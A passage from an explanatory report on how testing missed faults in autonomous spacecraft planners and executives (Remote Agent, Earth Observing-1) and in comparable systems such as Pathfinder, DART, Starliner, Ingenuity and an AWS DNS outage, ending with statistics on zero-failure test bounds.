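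Havelund and colleagues also note that Remote Agent was a flight experiment, so it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. This probably made the least difference. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, describe the usual approach for flight software as testing all paths through the code, which they considered infeasible for a system that had to respond to so many situations. The ground runs had already gone through the faulty loop thousands of times, and following every path within each thread would not have forced a switch between threads at the moment needed to trigger the deadlock. Ordinary flight software has had such failures too. Kuhn and colleagues cite the Mars Pathfinder lander, where a complex series of events deadlocked critical processes. Deep Space 1 had adopted Pathfinder's flight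 software as the basis for its own.

Remote Agent's experimental status affected what the testers looked for on the best platforms. A single command could shut Remote Agent down, so the team mainly needed to know that it could not endanger the spacecraft before then. They had it run a script that deliberately used up memory, processor time and radio capacity. Engineers reviewed its commands in the expected scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules. An executive that quietly stops uses no extra resources and issues no improper commands, so these checks were not designed to catch it.

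### Late changes to the flight

By the spring of 1999, many of the planner's tests were for a scenario that would no longer be flown. In March, the mission's managers decided that Remote Agent should not switch the camera off, because they worried about the effect on the camera's temperature. They also limited thrusting to about 12 hours, down from about four days in the six-day scenario. The team responded with the compressed two-day scenario, whose tight schedule led to the planner's thrashing that spring.

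Nayak and colleagues count 211 problem reports on the planner up to the end of 1998, most of them resulting from the formal tests. Another 22 planner problems went to the change board in 1999. The formal tests had found none of these, and the vast majority were cases of thrashing.

Some of the trouble came from the testers' wrong assumption that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn. Their test settings included no turns longer than that, but real turns could take over an hour. All-pairs testing cannot catch this kind of mistake because it combines only the values that testers supply.

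Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about the effects of the new scenario. They write in one passage that it fortunately exposed no new bugs, and in another that it caused new failures to produce a plan in time. The statements are compatible if slowness in an otherwise correct planner does not count as a bug, but the distinction hardly matters when a spacecraft needs a plan by a deadline.

The testers had knowingly taken this risk when they concentrated on small variations of the expected scenarios. Smith and colleagues later estimated how many tests it would have taken to cover the planner's goals more broadly. Allowing up to three goals of each type would have required 140 parameters. With three values for each parameter, all-pairs testing would have needed only 175 cases, fewer than the testers ran. But many of the automatically generated goal sets would have been impossible to achieve,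 and someone would have had to separate those from genuine failures. Smith and colleagues thought a program could remove many of the impossible sets using simple rules.

The team had no time for such a redesign in March 1999. Adapting the tests to changes in the software's inputs and interfaces took up about half of each round of planner testing, and the change board was turning down repairs because of the retesting they would need. In some cases, the team left a known weakness in the domain model unfixed and adopted an operating rule that kept the spacecraft out of the situation where the weakness mattered.

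Nobody had seen the deadlock, so there was no fix for the board to reject, and the board's caution was not why testing missed it. But because the planner's code and model were almost frozen, the team had to deal with the thrashing by changing the scenario and the tests.

### Tests at the boundaries

The team concentrated on the variation it considered most important, which was when the planner might have to replan after a failure. A request for a new plan could come at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day scenario. The engineers first designed the scenario to avoid the combinations of constraints that had caused thrashing, then looked for a small set of start times that could represent all the others.

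They did this by finding the times at which the structure of the plan would change. Suppose a photograph is due at noon and the spacecraft needs half an hour to turn towards the asteroid. Plans that start at 11:10 and 11:20 both include the turn and the photograph, and differ only in how long the spacecraft waits. A plan that starts at 11:40 has to omit the photograph. The boundary is at 11:30, and the engineers learn more from one test on each side of it than from many tests on the same side.

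The engineers used their knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 boundaries by hand. They wrote 88 tests with start times at, near or between these boundaries, about one test for every 2,000 possible start times. The tests uncovered two new bugs. From the results, the team calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of all start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days. The team prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if a request fell in one of those gaps.

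The estimate's accuracy depends on how completely the engineers listed the boundaries. If they missed one, the planner could have failed over a stretch of time that none of the 88 tests represented. Bernard and colleagues wanted to automate the analysis and use it throughout development, not only at the end. Even done by hand, it had a clear advantage over all-pairs testing because the engineers used the structure of the domain model to decide which differences between inputs mattered.

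Testing a sample of start times suits a planner because, with a fixed seed, its search follows the same rules each time, so a result at one start time is reasonable evidence about nearby ones. But the timing of the executive's threads could vary between runs, so the same scenario, started at the same second, could pass in rehearsal and deadlock in flight.

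## What did flight reveal about the planner on Earth Observing-1?

Earth Observing-1 was a small NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. NASA launched it in 2000 for a one-year mission, and by 2003 it was in its extended phase. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues point out in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* that a mission can take more risks in this phase than just after launch. JPL used the opportunity to fly the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that analyses pictures on board and decides what to photograph next. The software flew for far longer than Remote Agent, so it had more time to meet situations that its testers had not planned for.

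On 7 May 2004, the satellite photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and the software found signs of increased heat in the image. The software replaced a planned picture of another volcano with a second picture of Erebus, taken six and a half hours after the first. Chien and colleagues estimate that the same reaction would have taken 12 to 26 days with planning on the ground.

The package had a planner called CASPER and an executive called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language). Remote Agent's planner had built each plan from scratch, but CASPER kept one plan and continually repaired it. In *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, Tran, Chien and colleagues describe how CASPER responds when new requests need more memory than the satellite's image recorder has. It selects one conflict, chooses a remedy such as moving an observation, picks the observation to move, and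 finds a new time for it. It repeats this until no conflicts remain. CASPER can also delete an activity to resolve a conflict, so the mission can lose an image because of a conflict that exists only in CASPER's data.

SCL turned CASPER's activities into individual commands. It checked that the conditions for a command were met, that the satellite had received the command, and, after a delay, that the command had worked. It kept the satellite's current state in a database, and CASPER compared that state with its own predictions. The original flight software sat below SCL. Its fault protection could reject dangerous commands from any source and put the satellite into safe mode.

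### Handing over control

The team gave the software control in stages. The dates of these stages come from *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) and JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*.

| Date | What the software did for the first time |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Detected clouds in images on board |
| May 2003 | Sent commands through SCL |
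| July 2003 | Carried out plans that the planner had made on the ground |
| October 2003 | Planned and carried out a camera calibration and a downlink |
| January 2004 | Planned and took a picture |
| March 2004 | Chose a new target after analysing a picture |
| November 2004 | Became the satellite's main operations system |

In the early flight tests, the team restarted the processor after each run to restore the original software. All commands from SCL passed through one bridge program, which operators could switch off. The experiment also ran on the image recorder's processor, separate from the satellite's main computer.

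This approach exposed some faults while little depended on the software. In September 2003, one of the satellite's two cameras rejected a harmless test command because of an error in a part of the command that the simulated camera on the ground had never checked. On 19 November, the recorder's processor restarted midway through the planner's first attempt to take a picture. The flight software required a memory-checking task to run every eight seconds, and one of the new tasks had kept it from doing so. The engineers could not reproduce the restart on the ground and found the cause by reading the code.

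The early stages gave less practice in fitting the software into daily operations. JPL describes 14 anomalies in detail, and eight date from 15 November 2004 or later, around when the software became the main system. Those eight include all three that JPL classes as operator errors. In one, two procedures for loading the day's goals used different memory addresses, so CASPER received a file of random values. The software was also doing much more work by then, so the later dates alone don't mean it had become less reliable.

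### Six simulated years

Each ground test covered a week of operations. Cichy and colleagues described a test with 22 parameters for the satellite's state, such as whether a camera cover was open, and 14 for its goals and circumstances, such as the length of a ground contact. Even with only two values per parameter, this gives 2³⁶ combinations, or over 68 billion. At two hours each, running them one after another would take more than 15 million years. (JPL's figure is 2³⁸ because its list has two more parameters.)

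The engineers therefore started from a normal observing scenario and varied it, as the testers of Remote Agent's planner had done. They used three sets of tests:

- The baseline set contained the expected scenario and values, so the engineers could easily trace any failure.
- The stochastic, or random, set drew values from a bell curve around the expected ones. About 95% fell within the acceptable range, and the engineers shifted the curves to produce more unusual and extreme values.
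- The environmental set also introduced surprises during a run. The simulator could return an unexpected result from a command, or change any parameter at any moment to imitate a fault or an outside event.

An automated test harness ran more than six years of simulated operations in the first six months. Each new build of the software also had to run for a minimum time without an identified failure before it could fly:

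| Platform | Fidelity | Required running, in simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | Low: tested the models but not the timing | 1 year |
| Single-board computers | Moderate: ran the flight operating system | 1 month |
| Flight testbeds | High: ran the flight software | 1 week |

The required test time was shortest on the platforms most like the satellite because they could not run faster than real time. Many timing faults could appear only on those platforms, though, and a week is a short time in which to catch a rare one. Even the flight testbeds used simulations in place of the cameras, the image recorder and the transceiver (the radio for communicating with the ground).

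Cichy and colleagues had limited time, so they concentrated on safety. They considered a missed picture unfortunate but tolerable, and a threat to the spacecraft unacceptable.

### Four anomalies in flight

By July 2005, JPL had counted about 25 anomalies, four of which caused the loss of pictures. Many were minor, and anomalies were more frequent after new software releases. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) examine four cases closely in *Safe Agents in Space*.

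The engineers could reconstruct such cases from packets that CASPER sent about once a minute. Each packet was at most 248 bytes and contained CASPER's latest change to the plan and any reading that differed from its predictions. Tran and colleagues could use these packets to replay CASPER's decisions on a ground testbed if they could also recreate its starting conditions.

On 1 April 2004, the satellite photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and successfully extracted the parts of the image needed for analysis. But a bug in the flight software's time code made SCL's check run out of time, so SCL recorded a failure. Two analysis programs were due to use the extracted data. CASPER had already committed to the first, which was to start immediately, but SCL blocked it because its database showed no extracted data. The second was an hour away, so CASPER had time to remove it from the plan. Neither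 program ran, although the data was ready. Tran and colleagues suggest checking several database records before concluding that an activity has failed.

On 15 July 2004 (14 July in JPL's report), SCL blocked a scheduled downlink of pictures. Its model required the transceiver's voltage and current to be at the correct levels before SCL could switch the transceiver on. On the real transceiver, those readings are meaningless until it is on, so the condition could not work as intended. The simulator had hidden the mistake because it always held both readings at their "on" levels. SCL also would not erase the pictures from the recorder, because they had not reached the ground. Operators started the downlink by hand, and the team later deleted the condition from the model.

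The software had carried out downlinks successfully since January, so the faulty condition probably took effect with a later release. If so, the earlier successes were poor evidence about the new version of the model.

On 31 January 2005, operators opened an unscheduled contact and switched the transceiver on. CASPER received the new state and found a conflict with the next scheduled contact, which included a step to switch the transceiver on. Its model allowed changes only from off to on or from on to off, so switching on a transceiver that was already on broke a rule, and CASPER removed the contact. The operators switched the transceiver off when they had finished, which ended the conflict, but CASPER didn't restore the contact because it was due to start too soon. The team removed the rule after deciding that removing it posed no risk to the satellite.

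Tran and colleagues do not explain why testing missed this case. The environmental tests could have produced it, but only by changing this state shortly before a contact. A separate failure suggests that the tests included too little operator activity. In April 2004, a ground command overflowed a memory buffer and stopped the experiment for several days. Ground tests had not included the many routine commands that operators send in flight.

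Chien and colleagues explain that the software registers operators' actions as unexplained changes in the satellite. The software's own commands could cause a similar problem. If a device was due to come on at 10:00 but started slightly early, CASPER added the measured power use to the use it still predicted from 10:00. It could then delete later activities to prevent a power shortage that would never happen. Chien and colleagues would prefer the planner to suppress its response to such changes, but the drawback is that a real fault can look the same at first.

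On 26 February 2005, after the satellite photographed part of Peru, SCL commanded a camera cover to close. The cover closed, but a surge in processor load delayed the update to SCL's database, so SCL treated the command as failed and sent it again. This did no harm because the cover was already closed, but resending a command whose effect accumulates could cause trouble. Tran and colleagues recommend using two independent readings of a cover's position where the hardware provides them. They were still looking for the cause of the surge when they described the case.

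### Why the models were often wrong

Tran and colleagues call mistakes in the models the most common type of anomaly, and JPL agrees. However, of the 14 cases in the JPL report, six are labelled software errors, five modelling errors and three operator errors. The engineers also fixed two of the five modelling errors by patching CASPER's scheduling algorithm, which suggests that the engine was at least partly at fault. Modelling errors may still be the most common type among all 25 or so anomalies, but the 14 detailed cases do not establish this.

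There is good reason to expect many modelling errors, because the models were newer than the engines that used them. JPL had prepared the software for TechSat-21, an Air Force mission, and moved it to Earth Observing-1 when TechSat-21's launch became uncertain. Chien and colleagues report that they reused over 80% of the flight code but had to redo all the modelling.

To check the new models, the engineers compared CASPER's command sequences with those the ground team had written for the same requests, and looked into any important differences. They also compared the simulated results with telemetry from real observations, and people who had operated the satellite for three years reviewed the models. These checks are better suited to finding missing or misordered commands than to finding conditions the satellite had never met in normal operations.

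Above all, the simulators contained mistakes. To test a condition, engineers have to see what happens both when it holds and when it does not. The simulated transceiver always gave "on" readings, so SCL's condition held in every test. Unlike the Deep Space 1 deadlock, this error could not have appeared on the ground simulator, however many tests the team ran. A recording of a real contact might have exposed it, and the team could feed recorded telemetry into a ground copy of the software. Simulated tools can likewise hide errors when developers test AI agents.

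Simulators also gave the wrong timing. On the satellite, the command to start recording reached the cameras several seconds later than in ground tests, a serious delay for a picture that takes eight seconds. Flight experiments showed that the delay was consistent, so the team changed SCL's model to send the command earlier.

The focus on safety also made some errors harder to find. Both transceiver rules were too strict, which only stopped the satellite from doing something useful. Safety tests are better suited to finding rules that are too loose, because those may let through a dangerous command. The campaign had a program that checked whether CASPER had achieved its goals, but it could detect a needless refusal only if one occurred in the simulation.

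### Did the layered checks keep the satellite safe?

The designers wanted each layer to check the one above it. Experts on the satellite's subsystems listed possible hazards, and the team added every safeguard it could with reasonable effort. One hazard was pointing the cameras at the Sun with their covers open. Operators checked the satellite's orientation whenever the covers were open, CASPER planned turns for when they were closed, and SCL blocked turning scripts if the covers were open. If all these checks failed, the fault protection would put the satellite into safe mode.

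The anomaly of April 2004 is weak evidence that this arrangement ensured safety, although Tran and colleagues say it demonstrated this. The extraction had succeeded, and the analysis that SCL blocked would have been harmless. The evidence from July is more mixed, because one check wrongly prevented a downlink but another correctly stopped SCL from erasing pictures that nobody had received.

An incident on 19 June 2005 is stronger evidence because the planner made a real mistake. While resolving a conflict between two overlapping observations, CASPER left a command to open the camera covers in the plan without the matching command to close them. A later activity would have turned the satellite back towards Earth. SCL, the executive, used accurate information about the satellite to detect that the covers were open, and closed them before the turn.

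SCL could not check commands reliably when its data was out of date. It had a rule against stopping the recorder while the cameras were still collecting data, but on 11 August 2004 it let the stop command through a couple of seconds early. The command came so close to the end of the observation that SCL's database did not have the cameras' current state. JPL also reports that the engineers left out several checks for time-critical commands because data about the satellite did not arrive fast enough. For those commands, SCL behaved much like an ordinary command sequence.

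Some of the checks in SCL were not independent of CASPER's model, because Cichy and colleagues used a program to translate the model's constraints into checks. If the model says that an activity needs the recorder in a certain mode, the program writes an SCL check for that mode. These checks protect against bugs in CASPER's search and changes in the satellite between planning and execution, but not against a wrong constraint, because the check contains the same mistake.

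In their published example, the text and the code comments say that a camera's cover must be open for a calibration, but the model and the generated check both require it to be closed. This may be only a slip in the paper. Whichever version is correct, comparing the check with the model would not reveal a mistake, because the two agree.

The same weakness affected part of the testing, because on the workstations and single-board computers the simulator checked the timing and resources of each activity against the constraints in CASPER's own model.

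The team therefore wrote a separate safety monitor for its tests, and the monitor's developers did not know CASPER's or SCL's models. The monitor read the final spacecraft commands and tracked their effects with a state machine for each safety and operations constraint. A state machine is a simple program that records which state a system is in and which changes are allowed. The team treated any violation as a high-priority defect. Because the monitor checked the final commands, it could catch a dangerous sequence whether the fault lay in CASPER's model, SCL's model or either engine.

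The monitor was only partly independent. Its constraints came from the same safety and model reviews as the models' constraints, so it could not catch a hazard that the reviewers had overlooked. It also had nothing to reject when the software failed to act, as in the two transceiver cases. Separate development did not solve the simulator problem either, because two teams can make the same wrong assumption about hardware that neither has tested. Engineers outside the autonomy project wrote the simulator for the flight testbeds, but the testbeds still lacked a real transceiver.

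None of these layers could keep the planner, CASPER, running. On 2 May 2005, a new ground procedure deleted a file of goals while CASPER was reading it, and CASPER stopped. The satellite missed two scheduled contacts before operators started one by hand and saw that CASPER was sending no data. The layers had no commands to check once CASPER stopped, as when Remote Agent's executive stalled.

The published anomalies show that the software's failures usually did little harm. They are weaker evidence that the layers of protection prevented disasters. The worst loss among the cases described in detail was 11 pictures in February 2005, when CASPER got stuck in an abnormal state and kept deleting observations. Much of the protection came from safeguards that did not depend on the planner's model, such as the original fault protection, the separate processor and operators who could take over.

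### The later record

JPL acknowledges that the team did not originally intend the software to run around the clock and so did not test it as fully as operational software usually is. It still became reliable enough to keep. The satellite's yearly operating costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and the report attributes about $1 million of the saving to the software.

By the end of the mission, the satellite had taken 67,104 pictures and made 61,325 ground contacts, according to JPL. JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports that the software had issued about 3 million commands and, together with a related planner on the ground, had controlled everything except manoeuvres and orbit changes. NASA switched the satellite off on 30 March 2017 because it had run out of fuel, according to NASA's *The Little Satellite That Could*.

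This is much stronger evidence of practical reliability than Remote Agent's 35 hours, but the program changed during the mission. The team kept correcting the models, and *Timeline-Based Space Operations Scheduling with External Constraints* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2010) reports a new scheduling method that fitted in over 50% more pictures. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) credits a combination of formal and informal methods, testing, checks during operation and operating procedures for making such missions trustworthy. The final totals count pictures, contacts and commands but not anomalies, so they can't be used to calculate how often the software failed.

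## Do other autonomous systems show the same pattern?

Software without a planner has failed in much the same way as the software on Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1. Mars Pathfinder, the DART rendezvous spacecraft, Boeing's Starliner capsule and the Ingenuity helicopter all had to act for a time without help from the ground, but none made its own plans. The small satellite ASTERIA did carry a planner, and Amazon's cloud business runs a system that divides work between a planner and the programs that carry out its plans.

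### Mars Pathfinder: a fault that would not repeat

Pathfinder landed on Mars in July 1997 and carried out activities that operators commanded from Earth. Its computer then began to reset itself. Each reset preserved the data already collected but postponed the day's remaining activities until the next day.

In *What really happened on Mars*, Glenn Reeves (1997), who led the flight software team, traces the resets to a conflict between tasks sharing one processor. Eight times a second, a high-priority task distributed new instrument readings, and another task then checked that it had finished. If it had not, the computer reset. Some readings went to a low-priority weather task by a route that relied on a shared list, which only one task could use at a time. Occasionally, medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock on that list. The high-priority task then had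 to wait for the weather task, which had to wait for the medium-priority ones.

Programmers call this priority inversion because urgent work waits behind less urgent work. The weather task would have released the lock once the processor was free, but the deadline came first. Kuhn and colleagues described this as a deadlock, but a deadlock would not have cleared on its own.

The team had seen the problem before landing. Reeves does not say when, but writes in *Priority Inversion*, a later article, that the team was unable to catch it before launch. The fault occurred only when weather data coincided with a heavy load from the medium-priority tasks. Tests before launch went only up to the best data rates the team expected, and the actual rates from the surface were higher. When the engineers saw a reset, they could not reproduce it. They ranked it below the entry and landing software and ran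 out of time.

Reeves argues that this ranking was justified because the spacecraft could survive resets. The team had even tested several resets in a row during the descent through the atmosphere. His defence is fair with regard to the damage, since Pathfinder lost only some working time. But the engineers did not know the cause when they set the fault aside, so they couldn't know how often it would return.

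After the resets on Mars, the team repeatedly ran the same activities in the laboratory while a tool recorded what each task did. The fault appeared in less than 18 hours. The team fixed it by changing one option so that a low-priority task holding the lock would temporarily run at the priority of the task waiting for the lock. Because the option affected every lock of that type, the team consulted the operating system's supplier and tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

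### DART: a simulator with perfect readings

NASA's 2005 DART spacecraft (not the later asteroid mission) was meant to approach an old satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help, but it ran into the satellite. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART met none of its 14 objectives for close-range operations. It had no planner, and its software was mainly a timed sequence of fixed commands, which the contractor had adapted from a launch rocket.

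DART's navigation software estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimate with measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the readings of a GPS receiver, whose velocity reading was off by about 0.6 metres per second. The gain, a setting that controlled how much weight the software gave the measurements, was too low to correct the new estimate. This estimate drifted until the software reset it again, about once every three minutes throughout the mission. The thrusters kept firing to correct errors that did not exist, and used up fuel.

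No test had shown the loop because the simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly, much as the simulated transceiver for Earth Observing-1 always gave "on" readings. The real receiver's velocity reading had a known bias, but the people testing it saw no reason to correct the bias or copy it into the simulator, because most of the team thought that nothing used the reading. A poorly documented change had made the navigation software use the velocity reading after a reset.

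After most of the tests with real hardware, engineers found a missing unit conversion in a simulation, and correcting it led them to lower the gain. Launch was close, so they did not test the new setting properly. NASA's investigators later showed from the preflight test data that the original gain would have broken the cycle of resets. On Deep Space 1, managers had refused a late patch because they feared this kind of mistake.

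DART was also supposed to begin measuring its distance from MUBLCOM directly when it reached a certain point, but it missed that point by less than two metres. Its collision avoidance used the same faulty navigation data as its steering. DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second when it hit the satellite, but its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and backing off. Ground operators had noticed the high fuel use but could do nothing, because the designers had given DART no way to receive commands.

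The investigators criticised the fixed sequence for being unable to adapt to unexpected inputs. But a planner might not have prevented the collision, since it would have started from the same wrong position.

### Starliner: tests that stopped too early

Starliner made its first orbital flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. Its software timed manoeuvres by a mission clock set from the Atlas V rocket's clock. According to NASA's summary of its joint review with Boeing, a coding error made the capsule read the rocket's clock too early, before the rocket set the correct time during the final countdown. The capsule's clock was hours off, so the software treated the burn that should have put it into a stable orbit as long over and did not fire the engines. Controllers commanded the burn manually after radio trouble delayed them, but the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the International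 Space Station.

Boeing's joint simulations with the rocket's operator ended when the Starliner capsule separated from the rocket, before the burn due about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, acknowledged in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that running the test a few minutes longer would have exposed the error. The team had tested the mission in separate pieces because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. It had also not recognised how much depended on the clock. Mulholland denied that anyone had taken shortcuts.

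After the clock failure, engineers searched for other mistakes and found a second one while Starliner was still in orbit. A controller on the service module, the section that the capsule drops before re-entry, had the wrong map of the module's thrusters, so the module could have struck the capsule after separation. When engineers first tested that software, the real controller was in New Mexico for engine firings, so they used an emulator, a simulated stand-in, that also lacked the correct map. They found the error when they reran the test in the laboratory with the real controller. SpaceNews reports that they sent up corrected software about three hours before landing.

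NASA's final list had 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). One was to run an end-to-end test before every flight. This is a good way to catch the clock error, which would have appeared in any joint run that lasted long enough. It is much less likely to catch a race condition like Remote Agent's, which a full rehearsal had not triggered.

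### Ingenuity: two timing faults in two months

The Ingenuity helicopter stabilized and steered itself in flight, but it followed a sequence of commands from Earth and had no planner. On 9 April 2021, before its first flight, a rotor test ended early because a watchdog timer expired while the flight computer was switching from pre-flight to flight mode (NASA, *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14*, 2021). A watchdog timer stops an operation if the software does not report in time.

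The team prepared two repairs. NASA's *Work Progresses Toward Ingenuity's First Flight on Mars* (2021) describes one, which changed how the helicopter's two flight controllers start up. The other added a few commands to the sequence, slightly changing when the helicopter switched to flight mode. According to NASA's *Working the Challenge* (2021), the added commands worked in a full-speed rotor test on 16 April and avoided changes to flight software that had stayed the same for almost two years.

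The fault could still recur. The fourth flight failed to start on 29 April, which NASA (2021) said was in line with a known 15% chance of failure on each attempt. The team could accept this rate because a failed attempt left the helicopter safely on the ground.

It is unclear whether anyone had seen the fault before launch. NASA called the software change a fix for "a known issue", but it said this a week after the failure on Mars, so the issue may have become known only then. The fault occurs in 15% of attempts, and if the rate had been similar on Earth, a modest number of realistic trials would probably have revealed it.

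The second fault occurred on 22 May, during the sixth flight. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, explained in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* that the navigation camera lost a single image after about 54 seconds. Every later image had the wrong timestamp. The navigation software compared each image with where the helicopter should have been at the recorded time, so it kept correcting errors that did not exist. ScienceAlert quotes Grip as reporting tilts of more than 20 degrees. Ingenuity still landed safely, close to its target.

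The damage came from the software's failure to realign the images with their times after one image was lost. The loss alone should have mattered little. Remote Agent was similarly vulnerable to lost messages. Grip's account does not mention a ground test that simulated losing an image in mid-flight.

### Planners since Earth Observing-1

JPL flew the planner MEXEC on ASTERIA, a briefcase-sized satellite, from 4 to 20 September 2019. In this cautious test, Troesch and colleagues had MEXEC reproduce ordinary command sequences, with rules that forced the tasks into a fixed order. They acknowledge that this did not seriously exercise its planning. If any task did not fit the schedule, the satellite's fault protection would clear the plan and stop MEXEC.

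Ground testing caught a timing fault. ASTERIA reported each command sequence as complete as soon as it started, so MEXEC could send the next command while previous ones were still running. The team saw this on the testbed and added a condition that prevented it. A smaller timing fault appeared both on the ground and in flight. MEXEC rounded the clock down to whole seconds, so tasks occasionally started a second late. The team accepted this because ordinary sequences may also start late.

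The engineers also looked for race conditions in the command that shuts MEXEC down. If fault protection stopped the planner before the executive, the executive might load another set of tasks and restart the planner. They designed and tested the shutdown for such cases.

A second experiment would have let MEXEC replan after unexpected events, but ASTERIA lost contact with Earth before the experiment could run. On the testbed, MEXEC recovered all four times that the simulated satellite built up too much spin in the wheels that control its orientation. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one scenario, simulated on the ground.

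Perseverance's planner would be the most informative case because it shares with MEXEC the code that searches for free slots in the schedule, though its planning algorithm is more specialised and has fewer choices to make. The table below has no entry for it or for planners on small satellites after ASTERIA, so the cases here cannot show whether newer planners have had the same kinds of failure.

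### Amazon's planner and enactors

The closest match to the Deep Space 1 deadlock is a data-centre outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS lost access to DynamoDB, one of its main databases, in its Northern Virginia region because of an error in DNS, the system that converts names, such as those of websites, into computers' numerical addresses. DNS returned no address for DynamoDB for more than two and a half hours, and other AWS services had problems until the following afternoon.

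AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program called the DNS Planner, which regularly writes a plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails. Unlike a spacecraft plan, the DNS Planner's plan describes a desired arrangement of machines and has no timed activities. But AWS, like Deep Space 1, used separate software to make plans and to carry them out, and in both cases the fault was in the software that carried them out.

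Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published an automatic transcript of a talk in which Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, went through the failure. With Howard's made-up plan numbers, it ran as follows:

1. One Enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use, and starts to apply it.
2. It needs a lock for each address it updates. Other Enactors keep getting there first, so it waits and retries several times.
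3. Meanwhile, the Planner writes dozens of newer plans. A second Enactor applies plan 145 and starts deleting very old plans.
4. The first Enactor finally gets the lock. It does not repeat its check, and replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The live address record is now empty.

The Enactors could not repair the damage because each update had to save the previous plan in case operators wanted to return to it, and that plan no longer existed. Operators had to restore the record by hand, and some of their tools did not work because they relied on the Enactors.

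Remote Agent's faulty thread also acted on a correct check after the facts had changed. The gap between the check and the action lasted only a moment. At AWS the gap was normally short too, but repeated delays made it long enough for the Planner to produce many new plans.

Howard does not report that any test had shown the race. He thinks a unit test, which checks one small part of a program, could run a million times without producing it. Even if a test failed once, an engineer might rerun it, see it pass and blame a temporary glitch. Pathfinder's engineers had faced a similar problem with a reset they could not reproduce.

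Before the outage, AWS had no formal model of this system to use for model checking. When the engineers built one afterwards, they found that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that modelling the design at the start would not have caught the race. The post also lists the locks, clean-up, spare Enactors and saved plans as sensible protections that together caused the outage.

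The recovery exposed another problem, for which AWS had no set procedure. During the outage, the software that manages the physical servers had lost its temporary claims on many of them. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many claims at once that they expired before it could finish. AWS promised a new set of tests for the recovery process.

AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide, which froze the addresses. The engineers had validated a fix by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October.

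### The cases side by side

| Case | Planner? | Trigger | Seen in a test first? | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder resets, 1997 | No | Low-priority task held a lock under heavy load | Seen before landing, did not repeat | Tested loads too low; other work came first |
| DART collision, 2005 | No | Biased velocity reading and low gain | No, though the bias was known | Simulator had no bias; late change barely tested |
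| Starliner clock, 2019 | No | Capsule read the rocket's clock too early | No | Joint tests ended before the burn |
| Ingenuity watchdog, 2021 | No | Timer expired during change of mode | Unclear | Not explained |
| Ingenuity image times, 2021 | No | One lost image | None reported | Not explained |
| ASTERIA late tasks, 2019 | Yes | Clock rounded to whole seconds | Yes | Team accepted a one-second delay |
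| AWS outage, 2025 | Yes, on the ground | Delayed Enactor applied an old plan | None reported | Rare order of events; code had drifted from design |

The failures of Remote Agent and Earth Observing-1 look fairly typical beside these. Race conditions and misleading simulators affect software with and without planners. But the problems in making the plan itself, such as Remote Agent's thrashing or Earth Observing-1's planner needlessly deleting a radio contact, have no counterpart in the other cases.

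The table can't show how common each cause is, because it includes only systems in which something went wrong. If a test catches a fault early, the engineers fix it and usually nobody outside the project hears about it. The ASTERIA entry is unusual because the team published minor faults from an experiment that succeeded.

Serious failures are also better documented than small ones. The DART and Starliner failures led to formal investigations, although NASA withheld the full DART report because of export controls. A planner that needlessly drops one photograph seldom prompts an investigation. Investigators also work backward from a known failure, which makes the missing test look more obvious than it was beforehand.

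Too few planners have flown for a comparison of failure rates to mean much. Even for Earth Observing-1, which has by far the longest record, JPL's detailed list of anomalies stops in 2005.

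## How much can passed tests prove about a rare failure?

A program that fails once in a thousand runs will usually pass its first hundred tests. A clean record therefore can't show that the failure rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate could plausibly be.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that a single run fails. Each run then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and look for the value of p at which

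(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate p were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of test campaigns of this length would have no failures. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, which would require an assumption about how likely each value of p was before the tests.

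Nicola Muscettola told JPL that the team had run Remote Agent about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. By the formula, the failure rate could still have been as high as 0.1% per run.

For software that runs continuously, counting hours is more natural. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and t failure-free hours are consistent with a rate of up to 3/t. The 300 failure-free hours that Havelund and colleagues report are thus consistent with up to 0.01 failures per hour. In flight, about 20 hours passed between the start of the scenario and the first visible sign of the deadlock. At 0.01 failures per hour, the chance of a failure within 20 hours is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%.

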